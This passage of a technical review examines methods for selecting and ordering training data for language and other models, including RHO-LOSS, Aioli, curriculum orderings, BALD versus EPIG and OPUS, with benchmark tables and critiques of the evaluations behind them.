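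A fair comparison also depends on when each run was planned to end. Training programs usually shrink the step size towards zero over the run, and a model performs best once that has happened. Suppose an engineer plans 12 hours for the selector and 24 for random sampling, then compares the two models after 12 hours. The selector's model is finished, but the random-sampling model is still being trained with large steps, and it might have done just as well in a run planned for 12 hours. Kaddour and colleagues found this mistake in several of the papers whose methods they re-tested. They gave every method the same time budget, shrank the step size over that budget and compared the final models. To make runs on different machines comparable, they measured time as the number of steps multiplied by the time one step takes on a reference machine.

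A fair test also requires tuning the random baseline as carefully as the selector and measuring something other than the loss the selector is designed to lower. Each run needs to be repeated with several random seeds, because the differences between methods are often smaller than the variation between runs.

### Excess loss

On images with wrong labels, RHO-LOSS beat uniform sampling by 2 to 6 points. Kaddour and colleagues tested it on text, along with selective backprop, which favours samples with a high current loss. They trained a 120-million-parameter version of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on C4, a large collection of web pages. The table gives the final loss on held-out text and the average score over three seeds on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

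| Selector | GLUE, 6 hours | GLUE, 12 hours | GLUE, 24 hours | Held-out loss, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 2.10 |
| High loss | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.9 | 2.18 |
| RHO-LOSS | 75.7 | 76.5 | 77.8 | 2.16 |

After 24 hours, the random baseline's GLUE score varied by 1.1 points between runs, so those gaps could be due to chance. The gaps after 6 hours are much larger than the variation between runs. On two other text collections, neither selector reached a lower held-out loss than the baseline.

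The RHO-LOSS paper proposed running the scoring on spare machines, so Kaddour and colleagues repeated the 12-hour test without counting scoring time. RHO-LOSS then reached a slightly lower held-out loss than random sampling (2.19 against 2.21) but scored lower on GLUE (77.2 against 77.8).

The result comes from a small model that saw each web page at most once, so it may not carry over to larger models or repeated data. It also doesn't settle whether Rho-1, which came a year later, beats random sampling, because Rho-1 scores single tokens. Any gain from Rho-1 could come as much from the higher-quality text used to train its reference model as from selecting by excess loss.

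### Domain mixtures

In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared methods that set how much of the training data comes from each source, such as books, code or scientific papers. They trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of sources and measured average test perplexity across the sources. Their baseline gave every source an equal share. The other methods could use up to ten extra training runs to find better shares.

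Besides DoReMi, the Aioli paper tested DoGE, which uses gradient alignment, and Skill-It, which first trains a separate model on each source to see how much that source helps with the others. The paper's own method, also called Aioli, measures progress during the run.

| Method | Signal | Combinations where it beat equal shares | Worst change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoReMi | Excess loss | 3 of 6 | +6.90 |
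| DoGE | Gradient alignment | 1 of 6 | +1.84 |
| Skill-It | Current loss times falls measured in advance | 5 of 6 | +0.55 |
| Aioli | Falls in loss measured during training | 6 of 6 | −0.20 |

In each round, Aioli spends part of the training on short stretches that each focus on one source, with a little of the others mixed in. After each stretch, it tests the model on held-out text from every source. Suppose a stretch on code lowers the loss on code by 0.05 and on question-and-answer pages by 0.02, but raises it on books by 0.01. Code then scores 0.06, the net drop in loss, and its share grows accordingly. This is the greedy rule with effects on other sources included. DoReMi works as if training on a source affected only that source. Chen and colleagues found that methods tended to do better when their assumptions about these effects were closer to the measured ones.

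Selecting data by measured progress can beat a simple baseline, though not by much. Aioli's average gain was 0.27 points of perplexity, or between 0.5 and 1.2 per cent depending on the combination of sources. The comparison also favours Aioli because it optimises the average loss over the sources, whereas DoReMi is designed to do well on the worst one. Aioli needs no extra training runs, but its repeated tests take some computation.

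Data shares learned on short runs can give much worse results than equal shares. When Chen and colleagues limited the extra training to half a run, all five methods did worse than equal shares on the full set of seven sources. One method reached a perplexity of 37.7, compared with 26.4 for equal shares. Letting Aioli adjust the shares during the full run improved the result in 28 of 30 cases.

### The order of the data

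A selector also determines when the learner sees each sample. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, isolated the effect of order by training on the same text in different orders, for up to 300 billion tokens. They sorted the text by fixed linguistic scores rather than progress signals: the age at which people learn its words, word frequency or the variety of its verbs.

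The sorted orders mainly helped small models. In random order, the loss of some small models rose again late in training, and the output layers of models with up to 160 million parameters showed signs of running out of capacity. Sorting largely prevented those signs, but the difference between sorted and random order had almost disappeared at 410 million parameters. Effects on accuracy were scattered. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one kind of grammar question by about 9 points on average, though not in the largest of these models, while sorting by word frequency lowered it on another kind by about 14. Sorting also changed when the models saw each domain, with program code coming early in the frequency order, so difficulty may not have caused these effects.

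Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025) used a score closer to learning progress in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*. They trained a model in random order, then measured how well each document's gradient aligned with the average gradient over the training data. They then trained new models on the same 10 million words for about ten passes, in an order based on these scores. Accuracy improved by up to 12.4 points for one type of model and 4.6 for another.

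These gains look much larger than any others in this section, but there are good reasons to discount them. Sorting from high to low scores worked about as well as sorting from low to high, so the direction can't explain the benefit. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that putting similar documents in the same batch may have helped. On the dataset with the 12.4-point gain, ordering the sources by hand gained 11.8 points for the same type of model, which suggests a weak random baseline. For the other type of model, the random baseline ended training with a higher held-out loss than it started with on two of the three datasets. Each setting had only one run, and the headline figures are the best of many. The method also needs a complete training run before the real one begins.

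Training loss may mislead any selector that relies on it. Some of the sorted runs had severe loss spikes, including the run that produced the best model. Across all 84 models, the size of the spikes didn't predict the change in benchmark accuracy. When the data arrive in sorted order, a jump in the loss may only mean that the next documents are harder.

### Learning that doesn't help the target

A learner can gain a lot of information without getting better at its task. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) proves this for BALD, the active-learning score that measures expected information gain about a model's parameters.

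In their example, a model has to learn an unknown smooth curve, but only the curve's values between 0 and 1 matter. The correlation between the curve's heights at two points a distance d apart is e^(−d²), so a measurement gives almost no information about points more than a few units away. The model takes M measurements, at M, 2M and so on up to M². With M = 10, these are at 10, 20, …, 100. Each gives about half a bit of information about the curve, for a total of 5 bits. But even the nearest measurement is 9 units from the target interval, and the correlation at that distance is e^(−81), so together they give almost no information about the values that matter. As M grows, the total information about the curve grows without limit, while the information about the target interval shrinks to zero.

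BALD can fail because it favours unusual inputs, and a bigger pool contains more of them. Noise isn't the cause, since BALD subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the parameters were known, so a coin toss scores zero. In one experiment, accuracy fell as the pool grew, even though the new inputs came from the same distribution. Bickford Smith and colleagues also cite tests on questions about images, in which BALD didn't beat random selection until researchers had removed much of the pool.

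EPIG, a proposed replacement for BALD, measures how much a sample's label is expected to reveal about the label of a randomly chosen target input. It outperformed BALD by the most when the pool contained many irrelevant inputs.

The two gradient scores for training data differ in the same way. The self-score ‖g(x)‖² measures everything the learner would pick up from a sample, while the target score g(T)·g(x) measures only what carries over to the target set. The parallel isn't exact, because BALD chooses samples before anyone has labelled them, but it shows that a progress signal could solve the noise problem completely and still fill training with obscure facts that are new and learnable.

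### Progress on a target set

If irrelevance is the problem, scoring data by progress on a target set should do better. Wang and colleagues tested this with OPUS, which estimates how training on each sample would affect the model's performance on documents similar to a set of benchmark questions. They trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) on 30 billion tokens of web text, using either AdamW or Muon, a newer optimiser. Like OPUS, GREATS uses gradient alignment, but it doesn't account for how the optimiser reshapes the gradients. The table shows average accuracy on the ten benchmarks.

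| Model and optimiser | Random | High loss | GREATS | OPUS | Random, 60 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, Muon | 39.72 | 39.06 | 39.41 | 40.25 | 40.13 |
| XL, Muon | 40.29 | 39.82 | 39.23 | 41.75 | 41.29 |
| Large, AdamW | 39.29 | 38.94 | 39.67 | 41.43 | 39.60 |
| XL, AdamW | 40.36 | 40.02 | 39.25 | 41.01 | 41.29 |

OPUS beat random sampling every time when both trained on the same number of tokens, and in three cases out of four it also beat random sampling with twice as much training. Scoring slowed OPUS by 4.7 per cent, so it used slightly more computation than the baseline in the equal-token runs. Giving the baseline 4.7 per cent more training would add less than 0.1 points, since doubling its training added at most 1 point.

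The size of OPUS's gain over random sampling is unclear. For GPT-2 XL with Muon, almost four fifths of it comes from WSC, a test with 104 two-choice questions about what a pronoun refers to. OPUS raised the WSC score from 36.5 to 48.1 per cent, which is 12 more correct answers but still below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Leaving out WSC cuts the lead for GPT-2 XL from 1.46 points to 0.34, but the lead for GPT-2 Large with AdamW stays at about 2.2 points.

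The choice of settings adds to the doubt about OPUS's advantage over random sampling. Wang and colleagues tried seven versions of OPUS on GPT-2 Large with Muon, with averages from 39.34 to 40.25. Two averaged less than random sampling, and the table above shows the best of the seven. The lowest average came from the version that compressed the gradients least, which should have scored the training data most accurately, so much of the spread is probably chance.

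Lower loss doesn't guarantee higher benchmark accuracy. When GPT-2 XL was trained with Muon, selecting high-loss examples led to lower loss on held-out web text than random sampling did, but also to lower benchmark accuracy.

A selector that follows a narrow target set may also neglect everything else, but OPUS shows little sign of this. On six tests that played no part in building the target set, GPT-2 XL averaged 40.1 per cent with OPUS and 38.1 with random sampling. Matching the target set to the benchmarks may not have helped, though. On the original ten tests, the matched target set gave 41.75 per cent and an ordinary held-out sample of text gave 41.03. Without WSC, the ordinary sample did better, with 41.4 per cent against 41.0.

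The score is a first-order estimate, so it ignores the curvature of the target loss. Suppose the step size is 0.05 and two samples each move the parameters along a different direction, exactly as a step on the target gradient would. In the first direction, the target gradient is 2 and the curvature is 36. The estimated gain is 0.05 × 2² = 0.20, but the loss curves back up so sharply that the true gain is only 0.20 × (1 − 0.05 × 36/2) = 0.02. In the second, the gradient is 1.5 and the curvature is 2, so the estimated and true gains are both about 0.11. The selector picks the first sample, although the second would reduce the loss about five times as much. OPUS's overlap penalty doesn't correct this, because it compares a sample only with others in the batch.

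The extra computation also limits the method. Without OPUS's shortcuts, scoring would make training more than 3.5 times slower, and building the target set takes further computation before training starts.

GREATS in fine-tuning and CompassPlay in self-play also brought only modest gains. The largest claimed saving comes from Wang and colleagues, who continued training an 8-billion-parameter model on scientific text. The model did better on science tests after 0.5 billion tokens chosen by OPUS than after 3 billion tokens without selection.

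### Where selectors help

The time selection takes and the share of useful data explain much of this pattern. Suppose a fraction u of the pool is useful, a model learns nothing from the rest, and a step with selection takes c times as long as a random one. A perfect selector needs u times as many steps as random sampling, so it takes uc times as long in total. It saves time only if u is less than 1/c. Kaddour and colleagues measured a c of 5.3, so less than 19 per cent of the pool would have to be useful for selection to save time. Web collections such as C4 have already been partly cleaned, and a model can probably learn something from most of their pages. OPUS adds much less time per step, which raises the limit to about 96 per cent, so even a fairly clean pool leaves some room for a gain.

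Selection helps more than this calculation suggests when some of the data is harmful, because skipping a mislabelled example also keeps it from making the model worse. The RHO-LOSS results on images are consistent with this, but the benefit depends on a signal that distinguishes noisy examples from useful ones, which high loss doesn't do.

Selectors should also have a larger advantage over random sampling when data is repeated, since the fraction of the pool that is still useful shrinks as the learner masters more of it. The evidence for this is weaker, because the BERT runs on C4 never repeated a page, and the experiments by Schoenegger and colleagues repeated data but had poor baselines. A selector would have to keep measuring examples throughout training, because permanent filtering held back large models that trained for many passes.

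Progress-based selectors beat random sampling most clearly in reinforcement learning with many impossible tasks. In the Crafter experiment from *OMNI*, random sampling used 91 per cent of its training on impossible tasks, so a perfect selector could have given the agent almost 11 times as much useful practice. Selecting tasks by learning progress raised the success rate on useful tasks about fivefold. Scoring the tasks also takes little extra compute, because the solve rates come from attempts that the agent makes anyway.

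Selectors can save less time when training language models. In Koyluoglu's test, about half of the mathematics questions contributed nothing to a GRPO update, so even a selector that perfectly predicted which ones could cut training time by at most about half. DAPO saves less because it still generates the answers it discards.
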